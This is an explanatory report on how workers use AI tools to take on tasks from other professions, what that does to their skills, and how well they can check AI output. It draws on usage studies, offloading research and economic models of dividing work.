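# Cognitive offloading to AI and expertise when workers take on tasks from other professions

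## What cognitive offloading, expertise and oversight mean

Cognitive offloading is using something outside the head, such as a shopping list, to do mental work that a person would otherwise do unaided. This report covers a newer case, in which workers use AI tools to do tasks that used to go to someone in another profession. The worry is that people who hand over the thinking lose the ability to do it, or never gain it, and so become worse at noticing when the AI is wrong.

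For example, a marketer at an online shop wants to know whether a discount email kept customers from leaving. A few years ago, the marketer would have asked a data analyst. Now the marketer gives the customer database to an AI agent, a program built on a language model that can work through a job in many steps, writing and running its own code. The agent returns a chart and the conclusion that customers who got the email were 30% less likely to leave.

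Suppose the analysis has two faults. The agent counted some customers twice, so the total reads 61,000 when the shop has about 40,000. The analysis also ignores that the email went only to people who had opened an earlier one, who were less likely to leave anyway. The marketer may well catch the double counting, because anyone in that job knows roughly how many customers the shop has. The skewed comparison is harder to notice because it produces no odd number. The marketer chose the mailing list and so knows who got the email, but has never learned why that undermines the conclusion. An analyst would have asked who got the email before looking at the chart.

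An occupation can be seen as a bundle of tasks. An analyst's tasks include cleaning data and choosing fair comparisons, and a marketer's include writing campaigns and deciding who receives them. Cross-role work means doing a task that historically belonged to a different occupation (OpenAI's researchers call it "task crossover" in a usage study). For data analysis, the analyst is the specialist, or insider, and the marketer is an outsider. Outsiders differ in knowledge distance, which is how far their own field is from the task's field. An accountant who analyses customer data is an adjacent outsider, and a florist who does the same is a distant one.

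Expertise includes knowledge, skills and judgement. Cash, Kelly and colleagues (2026), in *Is AI making us stupid?*, define knowledge as information that a person acquired through study or experience and can retrieve from memory, and skills as learned behaviours, supported by knowledge, that are used to accomplish a task. Judgement is knowing which method suits the problem and when to doubt a result. Much of it is tacit, meaning that the people who have it cannot fully put it into words. For example, an experienced analyst may feel that a 30% effect from one email is too good to be true before working out what went wrong.

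Cash and colleagues also distinguish skills from basic cognitive abilities such as working memory and attention. Decades of attempts to train those abilities have mostly improved performance only on the trained task, so the researchers expect that disuse will not weaken the abilities much either. For the marketer and the analyst, the risk is to their skills. Cash and colleagues leave open how years of offloading, or offloading in early childhood, might affect basic abilities.

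### What earlier tools did to memory and skill

In *Cognitive Offloading*, the psychologists Risko and Gilbert (2016) give the standard definition of the term: any physical action that changes what information a person has to process in a task "so as to reduce cognitive demand". Examples include tilting the head to look at a rotated picture and setting a phone reminder. They also review what triggers offloading and how it affects the person afterwards. The triggers include the mental demands of the task and people's opinions of their own abilities, according to the highlights reprinted in Neuroscience News' *Using the Outside World to Save on Brainpower*. Those opinions can be mistaken, so people sometimes offload when they would do better not to, or don't offload when they should.

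Offloading can improve performance on a task but weaken memory of it afterwards. In a laboratory task in *Consequences of cognitive offloading* (Grinschgl, Papenmeier and Meyerhoff, 2021), people copied an arrangement of 12 pictures from one window on a tablet to another, seeing only one window at a time. They could look back at the original freely, but half of them had to wait two seconds each time. Those who had to wait memorised more and looked back less. They did worse at the copying but better on a surprise memory test. In another experiment, offloading still weakened memory even when people knew about the test in advance. The effect almost disappeared only when participants were both told about the test and forced to offload as much as possible. This suggests that people can offload and still learn if they intend to, but a marketer who wants an answer by a deadline may not have that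 intention.

Calculators are the best-studied case, and the results are better than many teachers feared in the 1970s. *The calculator analogy* (Voinea, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2026) reviews four meta-analyses (studies that pool the results of many others) and finds that calculators generally maintained or modestly improved mathematical learning. Gains were largest where teachers built lessons around the device. *Effects of hand-held calculators on precollege students in mathematics classes* (Ellington, 2000) pooled 53 studies and found no harm to pupils' operational or problem-solving skills, even in tests without calculators. But there was too little data to settle whether those skills lasted, which is the most important question for a working life.

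The averages also don't show how pupils differed. In an experiment described in Vanderbilt University's *Calculator + math skills = A-OK* (2008), Bethany Rittle-Johnson and Alexander Kmicikewycz had third graders spend a class period on multiplication problems, some working out the answers themselves and others reading them off a calculator. Pupils who already knew some multiplication facts did equally well afterwards either way, but those who knew few did worse if they had used the calculator. One class period of arithmetic is weak evidence on its own, but if the pattern holds for AI, outsiders to a profession have more to lose from offloading than specialists do.

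Prior knowledge also helps a person notice a wrong answer. The Education Endowment Foundation's *What maths teachers need to know about pupils using calculators* gives the example of 4271.3 × 289.6. A pupil who sees that this is roughly 4000 × 300 = 1,200,000 will know they mistyped something if the calculator shows about 123,000. The marketer's 40,000 customers are the same kind of estimate, but the marketer has no estimate to check the skewed comparison against.

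The evidence on navigation is weaker than its reputation suggests. Miola, Muffato and colleagues (2024), in *GPS use and navigation ability*, reviewed 23 studies and found that people who used satellite navigation more tended to know their surroundings less well (a correlation of −0.18) and to report a poorer sense of direction (−0.25). The pooled effect for finding the way was close to zero and very uncertain. They rated 69% of the studies at moderate or high risk of bias. All five studies that asked people about their GPS habits found a negative link with knowledge of the surroundings, but of the six experiments that gave people a GPS device, two found better knowledge, two found worse and two found no difference. The correlations may arise because people with a poor sense of direction use GPS more.

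In a well-known 2011 paper on search engines, Sparrow, Liu and Wegner reported that people who expect to find information again later remember less of it and more about where it is. Gong and Yang (2024), in *Google effects on memory*, pooled 35 comparisons from this line of research and found a moderate effect on average. Individual results ranged from −0.85 to 4.38 standard deviations, so the average is a poor guide to any one situation. The 2011 paper also reported that hard questions make people think of computers, but a replication, *No conclusive evidence that difficult general knowledge questions cause a "Google Stroop effect"*, could not confirm that.

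Searching online gives people an inflated sense of what they themselves know, as Matthew Fisher and two colleagues found in nine experiments published in 2015. This finding matters more for checking AI than the previous one, because people who mistake a tool's knowledge for their own have less reason to ask a specialist. In Eliseev and Marsh's (2023) replication, people who searched for explanations rated their own ability to explain higher than people who read the same explanations without searching. Ward (2021), in *People mistake the internet's knowledge for their own*, found that people who had used Google also overestimated how much they would know without it.

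*Meta-analytic investigations of the effect of cognitive offloading on memory-based task performance* (2026) pools experiments on memory tasks and finds that performance varies less from person to person when people can offload. This helps people with poor memories, but it also makes finished work a worse guide to how much its maker knows. That becomes a problem once an outsider and a specialist can hand in similar-looking reports.

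The calculator research is reassuring about AI mainly for people who still frame the problem and interpret the output themselves. Voinea and colleagues split tool use into three stages: framing the problem, transforming the inputs, and interpreting the output. A calculator does only the second, so someone splitting a restaurant bill still has to decide which numbers to add and why to divide. A language model can do all three, and its fluent prose already seems to contain the interpretation. A calculator is also almost always right if the user sets up the sum correctly, whereas a language model can give a wrong answer to a good prompt.

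### Deskilling and never-skilling

Deskilling is the loss of a skill through lack of practice. In *Deskilling and upskilling with generative AI systems*, Crowston and Bolici cite a company whose accountants relied on highly automated software. People noticed little wrong until the company replaced it with a less automated package. The accountants then could not carry out one of their own processes without the old software, and the organisation's work suffered.

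Never-skilling means failing to learn a skill because a tool did the work that a person would have learned it from. Cash and colleagues describe an experiment in which high school students practised new mathematics, some with an AI tool that would solve the problems for them. *Is AI making us stupid through cognitive offloading?* (Dolan, 2026) quotes figures from one of the researchers, Alp Sungu: students with AI access scored 48% higher on the practice problems and 17% lower on the later exam, which they took without it. Another group used an AI tutor that probed their understanding and withheld the answers, and they did no worse on the exam than students who had no AI, so the harm depended on which parts of the work students handed over to the AI.

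Losing a skill and never having learned it call for different remedies. A deskilled accountant might recover with some practice, but a marketer who never learned to analyse data would need to learn it from scratch.

"Deskilling" here means that people lose skill, but the word also has an older meaning, which causes confusion. Crowston and Bolici use it mainly for work that comes to require less skill, whatever happens to the people doing it. They discuss an experiment in which 50 people who could not program built a web page with an early language model, and 95% of them finished in about the same time as professional programmers. The task had been deskilled in the older sense, although no programmer had lost any skill.

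### Human oversight and automation bias

Human oversight means that a person checks AI output and corrects or rejects it where needed before it takes effect. One measure of how well this works is the detection rate, the share of errors in the output that a reviewer catches. The discount email example had two errors, so a marketer who spots only the double counting has a detection rate of one half.

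Reviewers let errors through for at least two reasons. One is ignorance. The marketer who accepts the skewed comparison would also have accepted it from a junior analyst. The other is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's answer despite contrary evidence or without looking for any. For example, a marketer may see the total of 61,000, know it should be 40,000, and still decide that the system must be counting old accounts. Specialists can do this too, particularly when they are busy. Training in data analysis would help with the ignorance but might not help with the bias.

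Crowston and Bolici argue that people who know a field can assess AI output faster and more accurately, and are less likely to accept a wrong or incomplete result. This is a plausible assumption of their model, but they did not measure it. If it is right, supervising an AI well takes the same skills that relying on it may weaken, which some writers call the paradox of supervision. Lisanne Bainbridge described a similar difficulty in industrial automation in 1983.

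How much this matters depends on how often the AI is wrong, which has changed quickly. At the end of 2026, AI agents work alone or in large teams and often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. The strongest models have solved famous open problems in mathematics, though methods for monitoring them remain imperfect. Many of the experiments on AI at work used much weaker systems. The web-page builders had a version of GPT-3, and a well-known study of management consultants used GPT-4. The error rates from those studies are out of date, but their findings about people who skip practice should stay relevant for longer because the learners have not changed.

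### The argument in three claims

The worry about cross-role work with AI combines three claims:

1. AI moves tasks across occupations.
2. The people who do those tasks with AI, or delegate them to it, lose skill or never gain it.
3. Their checking of AI output therefore gets worse.

Each can be true without the others. Tasks can move with no loss of skill if the marketer studies the agent's code and gradually learns to analyse data while the analyst goes on to harder problems. The accountants lost their skill even though they were doing their own jobs throughout.

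People can lose a skill and still be able to check some of the work that depends on it. The pupil with the rough estimate can catch a slip at the calculator without being able to do the full multiplication on paper. A company's checking can also get worse even though no one in it has lost any skill. If the marketer stops sending questions to the analyst, the skewed comparison goes uncorrected because the analyst, who would have caught it, never sees it.

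Work can improve even as checking gets worse, because the share of results that end up wrong is the AI's error rate multiplied by the share of errors the reviewer misses. Suppose an AI gets 10 results in 100 wrong and a reviewer catches 60% of the errors, so four wrong results get through. If a later model gets 2 in 100 wrong and the reviewer, now out of practice, catches only 20%, then 1.6 get through. That improvement could disappear if the AI is given a kind of problem on which it fails more often.

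Records of what people ask AI to do can show that tasks are moving between professions, but not what anyone has learned. To measure learning, researchers have to test people after taking the AI away. To measure how well people check AI output, researchers have to give reviewers output with known errors and count how many they find.

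## How often workers use AI for other professions' tasks

The most direct measurement of cross-role work comes from OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. In *Work at the Frontier*, Chin and Richmond (2026) randomly sampled more than 800,000 work-related messages from ChatGPT users in the United States and compared the task in each message with the sender's occupation. About one message in six concerned a task that historically belonged to another occupation. When they excluded tasks that many occupations share, such as writing emails and scheduling meetings, the share rose to 43.5%.

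Both figures describe the same messages, but they give very different impressions of how much work is moving between occupations. Knowing how the researchers assigned tasks to occupations helps in judging between them.

### How OpenAI sorted the messages

The senders belonged to eight occupation groups: customer experience, design, engineering, finance, human resources, legal, marketing and sales. The researchers took their occupations from the role they had entered for ChatGPT Business, a subscription for companies, but the messages came from the same people's individual accounts. For the tasks, the researchers used O*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of occupations and the activities they involve. A language model sorted the messages, and the researchers never read them.

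Suppose a marketer asks ChatGPT why the sign-up form on the company's website has stopped loading. The message goes through these steps:

1. The model checks that the sender is in the United States and has a known occupation, and that the message is about work. It can read up to nine earlier messages in the conversation for context.
2. The model picks a broad O*NET activity that fits the message. It then picks a detailed activity, which can come from that broad activity or from one of the five others with the most similar titles. For the broken form, the detailed activity would probably be "troubleshoot issues with computer applications or systems".
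3. If the detailed activity resembles work that belongs to a majority of the occupation groups, the message counts as generic. Troubleshooting does not, because the study treats it as an engineering task.
4. If O*NET links the activity to the sender's own occupation, or if the activity is similar enough to one that O*NET does link, the message counts as within occupation.
5. Any other message counts as cross-occupation.

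A program turns the title of each activity into a long list of numbers, called an embedding, so that titles with similar meanings get similar lists. The similarity of two lists *a* and *b* is the cosine of the angle between them, *a·b* / (|*a*||*b*|), which is 1 if they point in the same direction and near 0 if they are unrelated. Chin and Richmond set the threshold for "similar enough" at 0.80. The marketer's message would count as cross-occupation if the marketing activity closest to troubleshooting scored 0.55 (an invented figure), but as marketing if it scored 0.81.

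With a higher threshold, more work would therefore count as cross-occupation. Chin and Richmond give results only for 0.80, so it is hard to know how much the results depend on that choice. They also don't report how often human readers would agree with the model's sorting.

The method can also miss cross-role work. Data analysis is not one of the eight groups, and working out whether a discount email kept customers from leaving may be close enough to the marketing activities listed in O*NET to count as the marketer's own work. If so, the study would not count it as cross-role work, even though the marketer failed to notice a skewed comparison while doing it. The researchers also excluded messages about tasks from occupations outside the eight groups, such as healthcare.

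### Which tasks crossed, and who took them on

Of all messages, 61.5% were generic, 21.8% were within the sender's occupation and 16.8% were cross-occupation. Cross-occupation messages therefore made up 43.5% of the messages that were not generic, or 16.8 / (16.8 + 21.8).

That share ranged from 28% to 77% across groups. It was highest for customer experience workers, followed by designers (75%), human resources workers (69%), legal workers (56%) and marketers (53%). In engineering, finance and sales, most occupation-specific messages concerned the sender's own field. A high share can mean either that a group takes on many tasks from other fields or that it rarely uses ChatGPT for its own specialist work. Cross-occupation work made up only 11% to 30% of all messages, including generic ones.

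Marketing and engineering tasks were the most common in messages from workers outside those professions. Marketing tasks made up 28–29% of the non-generic messages from sales workers and designers. Engineering tasks made up 28% of the non-generic messages from designers and about 20–22% of those from customer experience and finance workers. Developing promotional materials, such as adverts, social media posts and flyers, accounted for a quarter of the marketing-related messages from people outside marketing, more than any other marketing task.

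Chin and Richmond also compared how much each occupation borrows with how much others borrow from it. The shares below are of all messages, including generic ones.

| Occupation | Its workers' messages about other occupations' tasks | Other workers' messages about its tasks (average across the other groups) |
|---|---|---|
| Design | 35.2% | 1.7% |
| Engineering | 18.5% | 7.4% |
| Marketing | 24.3% | 8.9% |

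Designers used ChatGPT a lot for other professions' tasks, but few people in other professions seemed to use it for design. This may be partly because of how the study classifies requests. A salesperson who asks ChatGPT to make a flyer or a campaign graphic is arguably doing a designer's work, but the study counts such requests as marketing.

The designers' 35.2% is also higher than the 30% maximum in the main results, probably because the table assigns each activity only to the occupation it resembles most. A task on the border between design and marketing can count as marketing in the table, even if the main classification counts it as part of a designer's job.

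A slightly larger share of messages from small workplaces concerned other occupations' tasks. Among the middle half of users by number of messages sent, 18.9% of messages were cross-occupation where the company's subscription had 2–5 seats, and 16.3% where it had more than 100. Chin and Richmond suggest that people in small organisations may have no specialist to ask. But they did not adjust for occupation or industry, and a large company may have bought only a few seats. The share showed no steady trend with subscription size among the heaviest users. It fell sharply with size among the lightest users, but only 197 of their messages came from the largest workspaces.

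The share of cross-role work differed by only about 2.5 percentage points between people with four colleagues on the same subscription and people with more than 100. If the lack of a specialist were the main reason for this work, people with more colleagues should do much less of it, so most of it probably has other causes.

### How much the 43.5% figure can support

The 43.5% figure depends heavily on which tasks count as generic, and the researchers decided some of these manually. For example, they classed editing written materials as generic because many occupations do it, but it is a central part of the job for some marketers. If 10 of the 61.5 percentage points of generic messages belonged to the sender's own occupation instead, the 43.5% would fall to about 35% with no change in the amount of cross-role work. The 16.8% would stay the same, so it is the safer figure to quote.

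Some of the cross-occupation messages also look like ordinary work. Calculating financial data was among the three most common finance tasks in all seven groups outside finance, and troubleshooting computer applications was equally widespread among engineering tasks. Salespeople calculated figures and office workers fixed their own software long before ChatGPT existed. Of the marketers' messages that most resembled customer experience work, 70.8% were about discussing goods or services with customers, which many marketers would consider part of their job. If a third of the cross-occupation messages were ordinary work of this kind, the headline figure would drop to about 34%.

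The study also has no earlier period for comparison, so it cannot show whether people do more of other occupations' work than before or now get help from ChatGPT with things they had always done. Chin and Richmond acknowledge this, but OpenAI's announcement, *How AI is expanding what people do at work* (2026), less carefully presents the results as a sign that many users are "expanding their role". In Axios' *Workers are crossing job boundaries with AI, OpenAI research shows*, OpenAI's chief economist, Ronnie Chatterji, says that AI is probably already making the boundaries between jobs more flexible. That may be true, but the study did not measure the change over time needed to show it.

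OpenAI has a commercial interest in the conclusion, since a tool that lets a salesperson do an analyst's work is easier to sell. Few other organisations could have done the study, because outsiders cannot see the messages.

The use of individual accounts is also a problem because people with a company subscription may do their main work there and keep their own account for other things, such as a side business. A finance worker who asks for an advert for a weekend pottery stall could count as doing marketing, although no task has moved between colleagues. The study gives no way to tell how common this is.

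A message also doesn't show that the worker finished the task. Chin and Richmond did not observe whether anyone used the output or how good it was, and they don't know whether a specialist reviewed it. A salesperson who asks what a contract clause means may be about to sign without consulting a lawyer, or may be preparing questions for one. The messages could look identical, even though using AI replaces the lawyer's check in the first case and might improve it in the second.

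### Evidence from other AI companies

*How AI Agents Reshape Knowledge Work* (Yang, Zyskowski et al., 2026) comes closer to measuring a change because it compares how the same people use two kinds of AI. The AI company Perplexity offers Search, which answers questions, and Computer, an agent that carries out whole tasks. When the same users gave both products nearly identical requests, Computer worked on its own for an average of 26 minutes per session and Search for 33 seconds. Users' requests fell outside their main occupation more often with Computer than with Search. If this holds more widely, the OpenAI study of ChatGPT messages may understate how much people take on other occupations' tasks when they use agents.

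In a summary of the study with the same title, Yang adds that cross-occupation requests to Search were mostly about digital technology, whereas those to Computer were more varied. About 23% of requests to Computer included a work activity that users had never attempted in Search, or 41% under a looser matching rule. Users may still have done the same work before by hand or in another company's product.

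The researchers inferred each person's main occupation from the topic that person asked about most often, in a sample of 8,000 users, because they did not know the users' actual jobs. This method would classify a marketer who mostly asks for help with software as a technology worker, and would then count that person's questions about marketing campaigns as cross-occupation. It may also exaggerate the difference between the products. If people send many more requests to Search than to Computer, their most common topic will largely reflect what they use Search for, so a larger share of their Computer requests will count as cross-occupation.

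Yang expects agents to draw people into tasks that are "costly to produce but relatively easy to verify". The study gives some evidence for the first half. The researchers estimate that Computer cut the time for matched tasks from 269 minutes to 36, although this relies on assumptions about how long each step would take a person. They have much less evidence on verification. Follow-up requests to Computer were more often about checking or extending the work, but the researchers measured quality by whether users sounded dissatisfied in their next message, which happened 55% less often per request with Computer. This measure is least informative when people work outside their own field, because a marketer who doesn't notice a skewed comparison won't complain about it.

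The data also cover only the first three months after Computer's launch in February 2026, when its users were mostly enthusiasts. However, *The Shift to Agentic AI* (2026), a study of OpenAI's coding agent Codex, reports a similar pattern. People and organisations use agents for a wider range of work as they adopt them more deeply, though software is still the most common use. This wider range of work may still be within users' own occupations.

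In Anthropic's *Economic Index June 2026 report* (2026), 82% of about 9,700 surveyed users of its Claude models said AI had increased the scope of what they do. Microsoft's *2026 Work Trend Index Annual Report* (2026) surveyed 20,000 knowledge workers in 10 countries, and 58% said they were producing work they could not have produced a year earlier. Among the 16% whom Microsoft classed as its most advanced users, the figure was 80%.

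Neither question was about other people's occupations. An analyst who can now handle a much larger dataset would say yes to both while still doing data analysis. Anthropic surveyed its own users and left out infrequent ones, and Microsoft excluded anyone who never uses AI at work, so both surveys probably overstate how common such gains are in the workforce. In Anthropic's survey, 27% of respondents also said AI saved them money on services they would otherwise have had to buy. This narrower question may come closer to measuring cross-role work, since some of those services may have been the work of a lawyer or designer, although others may have been software.

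Anthropic also linked the survey answers to a sample of each respondent's Claude sessions. Managers made up 23% of respondents, but management tasks made up only 4% of sessions. Anthropic takes this as a sign that managers use Claude for things other than managing. They may be writing code or analysing data that they used to leave to their staff. Or they may be using Claude for the reports and emails that managers have always written, and doing the managing itself in meetings.

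Google's usage data are much larger but cannot measure cross-role work. *Google's AI & Economy ATLAS v1.0* (Iscenko, Strand and colleagues, 2026) analysed nearly 15 million interactions with Gemini and other Google AI products and matched the work-related ones to occupations by topic. A conversation about a contract therefore counts towards lawyers whether a lawyer or a salesperson started it. The paper reports that AI use reaches occupations with about 88% of US employment, but some of that use could come from people in other occupations, so the figure does not show how many occupations have members who use AI themselves.

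Research inside companies can show what people do with AI output. The Irish Times' *That's not your job*, a column from the Financial Times, describes forthcoming research on video games companies where artists use AI to write code and programmers use it to make artwork. The column also mentions a Dutch advertising team whose senior creatives began producing polished images themselves. These cases confirm that some tasks move between professions, but they come from too few companies to show how common this is.

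### Job boundaries moved before AI

Jobs were changing long before language models existed. In *The Evolution of Work in the United States*, Atalay, Phongthiengtham and colleagues (2019) counted words associated with different kinds of task in about 7.8 million job adverts published in the Boston Globe, the New York Times and the Wall Street Journal between 1950 and 2000. Words for nonroutine analytic tasks rose from 2.9 to 5.5 per 1,000 words, while words for routine cognitive tasks fell from 2.0 to 0.9.

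Analytic words can become more common in job adverts because employers advertise for more analysts and fewer clerks, or because they ask clerks to do more analysis. Atalay and colleagues separated the two effects and found that changes within job titles accounted for 88% of the overall change in tasks. For example, adverts for managers increasingly emphasised building teams, coaching and dealing with customers.

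This finding supports the idea that a job title is a poor guide to what its holder does, but it is not direct evidence that tasks moved between occupations. A manager who starts coaching staff has a different job from before, but may not have taken the coaching over from anyone else. Typing is a clearer case because, as the Irish Times column points out, other workers took it on when most typists' jobs disappeared.

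Some of OpenAI's 16.8% could also reflect changes that happened before ChatGPT and for other reasons, because O*NET describes how occupations divided up tasks in the past. If marketers had already been fixing their own web pages for years, but the database still listed this as an engineer's task, every message they sent ChatGPT about a broken page would count as crossing a boundary.

To separate the effect of AI from these older changes, researchers would need to compare what workers did with and without it. There is little evidence of this kind, and it shows less movement into other professions' tasks than the usage data does. *Metacognitive Scaffolds Create Productive Friction for AI-Assisted Knowledge Work* (2026) cites a large field experiment in which knowledge workers saved time with AI but did not detectably change their mix of tasks. It also cites a two-year study in which software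 developers who used AI to complete their code as they typed moved further into their own speciality, spending more of their time on core coding and less on project management. But code completion mainly helps people who already write code, whereas an agent can build a working page for someone who has never written any.

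## Why workers keep a task they once passed to a specialist

An analyst will usually do an analysis better than a marketer, but asking the analyst takes effort. The marketer has to explain the question, wait until the analyst has time, and often explain it again if the first chart doesn't quite answer it. AI makes it easy for the marketer to skip these steps and do the analysis alone. Whether the marketer should do so depends on how much time and effort the handover would take and how much worse the marketer's own analysis would be.

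### The gains and costs of dividing work

*The Division of Labor, Coordination Costs, and Knowledge* (Becker and Murphy, 1992) argues that how far people specialise is more often limited by the cost of coordinating specialists than by the size of the market, which Adam Smith thought was the main limit. In the paper's model, workers start out identical and become good at a task by learning and practising it. A surgeon who operates every day does better than a doctor who operates occasionally, and also has more reason to study surgery.

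If *n* workers divide the tasks among them, each worker's net output is *B(n) − C(n)*, where *B* is output per worker and *C* is the cost per worker of coordination, including misunderstandings, shirking and hold-ups. Both grow with *n*. The best team size is where adding one more specialist would raise output per worker and coordination cost per worker by the same amount.

People gain more from specialising when learning one task thoroughly raises their output more. In the simplest version of the model, output per person, *B*, is proportional to *n^θ*, where *n* is the number of specialists and a higher *θ* means that such learning raises output more. With a *θ* of 0.5 (an invented value), each of four specialists produces twice as much as someone working alone. With 0.1, each produces only 15% more, and the time spent in a few meetings could cancel that gain. If AI supplies much of what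 a specialist had to learn, *θ* falls and people should keep more tasks for themselves.

But the same model also supports the opposite result, because it assumes that general knowledge makes specialist training more productive, and so people specialise more as knowledge grows. Becker and Murphy estimate that probably no more than 15% of physicians in the nineteenth century were specialists, compared with over 75% in the United States when they wrote. If AI mainly helps analysts become better analysts, companies could divide work more finely than before.

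*Hierarchies and the organization of knowledge in production* (Garicano, 2000) describes how production workers learn to solve the most common or easiest problems and pass the rest to specialists. This saves the workers from learning things they would rarely use, and the specialists from spending time on easy questions. In a law firm, for example, a junior lawyer might handle a standard lease and take an unusual clause to a partner. In *The Return to Knowledge Hierarchies*, Garicano and Hubbard used the earnings and organisation of US lawyers to estimate that such hierarchies raise the industry's production by at least 30%. The estimate assumes a version of the same theory, so it depends on that theory being right.

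### When AI answers the question

In Garicano's hierarchy, workers ask for help when they reach a problem they can't solve. Without AI, a marketer trying to work out whether the discount email kept customers from leaving would probably get stuck and call the analyst. With an AI agent, the marketer gets a chart and a conclusion whether the question is easy or hard.

The marketer now has to recognise a hard question without having tried and failed to answer it. Counting how many people opened the email is easy and working out what the email caused is hard, but the two requests look similar to someone who has never studied data analysis. The marketer therefore needs some of the expert's knowledge to know when to ask for help.

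Becker and Murphy point out that most paediatricians do not specialise in particular childhood diseases, partly because parents often don't know what is wrong with their child. If every paediatrician were highly specialised, parents would have to take the child to several of them to get adequate care. A general paediatrician can recognise when a child needs a liver specialist. An AI tool could similarly refer the marketer to an analyst when the question is difficult, but it would have to detect when its own answer is likely to be wrong.

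*AI and jobs* (del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues, 2025), a review of research on AI and employment, reports that workers gain more from AI when they know the project well and judge their own abilities accurately. A marketer often knows the project well but misjudges their own abilities. A later section covers the evidence that people misjudge their own error rate.

AI also changes how much of a task people check. Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026), in *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, give the example of a data scientist who defines a question, fetches data, analyses it, drafts a report and presents it. If AI does the middle three steps as one "chain", the data scientist checks only the draft report. Adding another step to the chain requires no extra checking, but it lowers the chance that the whole chain succeeds. If each step succeeds 95% of the time (again an invented figure),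 all three succeed about 86% of the time.

Companies can therefore benefit from giving AI a step that a person would do better, if a person would otherwise have to check the work before and after it. Demirer and colleagues found patterns consistent with this in two workflow datasets. AI did consecutive steps far more often than expected by chance, and it was more likely to do a given kind of step when it also did the neighbouring ones.

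By asking for one chart, the marketer also hands over the choice of data and comparison. Nobody looked at the step that double-counted customers, and the marketer could notice the error only because the total appeared in the report. In the model, checking takes time, but an outsider's checks may also be unreliable.

### A rule for keeping or handing over a task

A simple rule, which is only an illustration, puts these costs together. Keep the task if:

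*H > c + (p_o − p_s) × L*

- *H* is the cost of handing the task over, such as briefing the analyst, answering questions and waiting.
- *c* is the extra cost of doing the work oneself, meaning the marketer's time and AI fees minus the cost of the analyst's time.
- *p_o* and *p_s* are the chances that the outsider's and the specialist's results contain a serious error that nobody catches.
- *L* is what such an error costs.

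Suppose that handing over the analysis costs $200. With AI, the analysis takes the marketer three hours and would take the analyst two. If an hour of either person's time costs $50, and we ignore AI fees, the extra labor cost of keeping the task, *c*, is $50. The marketer has a 15% chance of making a serious error, compared with 5% for the analyst. If an error costs $1,000, keeping the task adds an expected 50 + 0.10 × 1,000 = $150. This is less than the $200 cost of handing it over, so the marketer should keep it. The table compares this example with other invented cases.

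| Case | *H* | *c* | *p_o* | *p_s* | *L* | *c + (p_o − p_s)L* | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | $200 | $600 | 40% | 5% | $1,000 | $950 | Hand over |
| AI | $200 | $50 | 15% | 5% | $1,000 | $150 | Keep |
| AI, costlier error | $200 | $50 | 15% | 5% | $5,000 | $550 | Hand over |
| Better AI, costlier error | $200 | $50 | 3% | 1% | $5,000 | $150 | Keep |

The last row shows why cross-role work should make sense more often as AI improves. The outsider is three times as likely as the specialist to make an error in both of the last two rows, but the difference between their error rates, which is what matters here, falls from 10 percentage points to two.

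Workers do too much cross-role work if they underestimate *p_o*, their own chance of making an error. Suppose a marketer has a 30% chance of making a $1,000 error but believes the chance is 15%. The marketer calculates an expected cost of $150, which is less than the analyst's $200, and keeps the task. The true expected cost is 0.30 × $1,000 = $300, so the company would have saved $100 by using the analyst.

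The same thing happens when someone else bears part of *L*. If an error costs the company $5,000 but only $1,000 of that comes out of the marketing budget, a marketer who looks only at that budget estimates that doing the task costs $150, and keeps it. The cost to the company is $550, which is $350 more than handing the task over. Analysts may also bear some of the loss in time spent reviewing and correcting the marketer's work.

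Other mistakes lead people to hand over too much. If the analyst's salary comes from another department's budget, the marketer may treat the analyst's time as free. The extra cost of doing the work then looks like $150 instead of $50, which brings the total to $250, so the marketer hands over a task that the company would be better off keeping in marketing. This probably happened often before AI, so some of the work people now keep may never have been worth passing on.

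AI can also reduce *H*. If an agent writes a clear brief and collects the data, handing over the task might cost $100 instead of $200, and the analyst becomes the better choice again in the second row of the table. Without an analyst to ask, *H* is much higher, which fits the slightly larger share of cross-occupation messages from small workplaces. The rule leaves out what each person learns by doing the task, so a series of decisions that each save money could still leave a company short of analysts.

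Freelance job posts are a rough test of whether people keep tasks they used to pass on, because clients who do a job themselves stop advertising it. *The Rebundling of Freelance Work in the AI Age* (Chin, Kala and colleagues, 2026), a study by OpenAI and the freelance platform Upwork, compared what people do in ChatGPT with what clients request on Upwork. Content writing made up 14.5% of the ChatGPT conversations but about 1.3% of Upwork job posts. Between early 2023 and early 2025, posts for content writing fell more than twice as fast as Upwork posts overall. Posts for video and animation, which people did much less often in ChatGPT, grew by about a third relative to the rest of the marketplace.

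This is roughly what the rule predicts. A client can read and judge a draft blog post, and a dull one does little harm, whereas a finished animation still took specialised tools and skills. But the pattern held in only 43 of 63 kinds of work. Another 14 declined on Upwork even though they were relatively uncommon in ChatGPT use, so clients using ChatGPT cannot explain all of the change. The study also could not follow individual clients, who may have stopped ordering blog posts altogether.

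### Whether more people can do expert work

In 2024, the MIT economist David Autor suggested that AI could let more workers with "complementary knowledge" take on some high-stakes decisions now reserved for doctors, lawyers and other elite experts. *Generative AI and Occupational Entry Barriers* (Hosseini and Lichtinger, 2026), which quotes this passage, gives the examples of nurse practitioners doing parts of a diagnosis and paralegals producing documents that used to need an attorney.

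Autor's argument assumes that the workers already know something relevant. A nurse practitioner has seen many patients and may notice when an AI's diagnosis doesn't fit the current one. The argument is therefore much stronger for workers from closely related professions than for those from distant ones, and it does not imply that someone without medical training could do a doctor's job with AI.

If more people can do expert work, the existing experts may earn less. *Does automation replace experts or augment expertise?* (Autor and Thompson, 2024) compares crossing guards, whose median earnings in the United States were $36,370 a year, with air traffic controllers, who earned $137,380. Both jobs involve preventing collisions, but almost anyone can learn to be a crossing guard, while air traffic controllers are paid partly for a skill that few people have.

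Autor and Thompson (2025), in *Expertise*, argue that automation's effect on pay depends on which tasks it removes from a job. If it removes the easier tasks, the remaining work takes more expertise, so wages rise and fewer people qualify. If it removes the hardest tasks, more people can do what is left, so employment rises and wages fall.

Computers took over routine work from both accounting clerks and inventory clerks. Accounting clerks lost basic bookkeeping and kept the problem-solving, while inventory clerks lost tasks such as computing prices and kept the counting and stocking.

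| Occupation | Workers in 1980 | Workers in 2018 | Real hourly wage in 1980 | Real hourly wage in 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accounting clerks | 1.62 million | 1.11 million | $13.07 | $18.17 |
| Inventory clerks | 0.54 million | 1.48 million | $14.30 | $12.43 |

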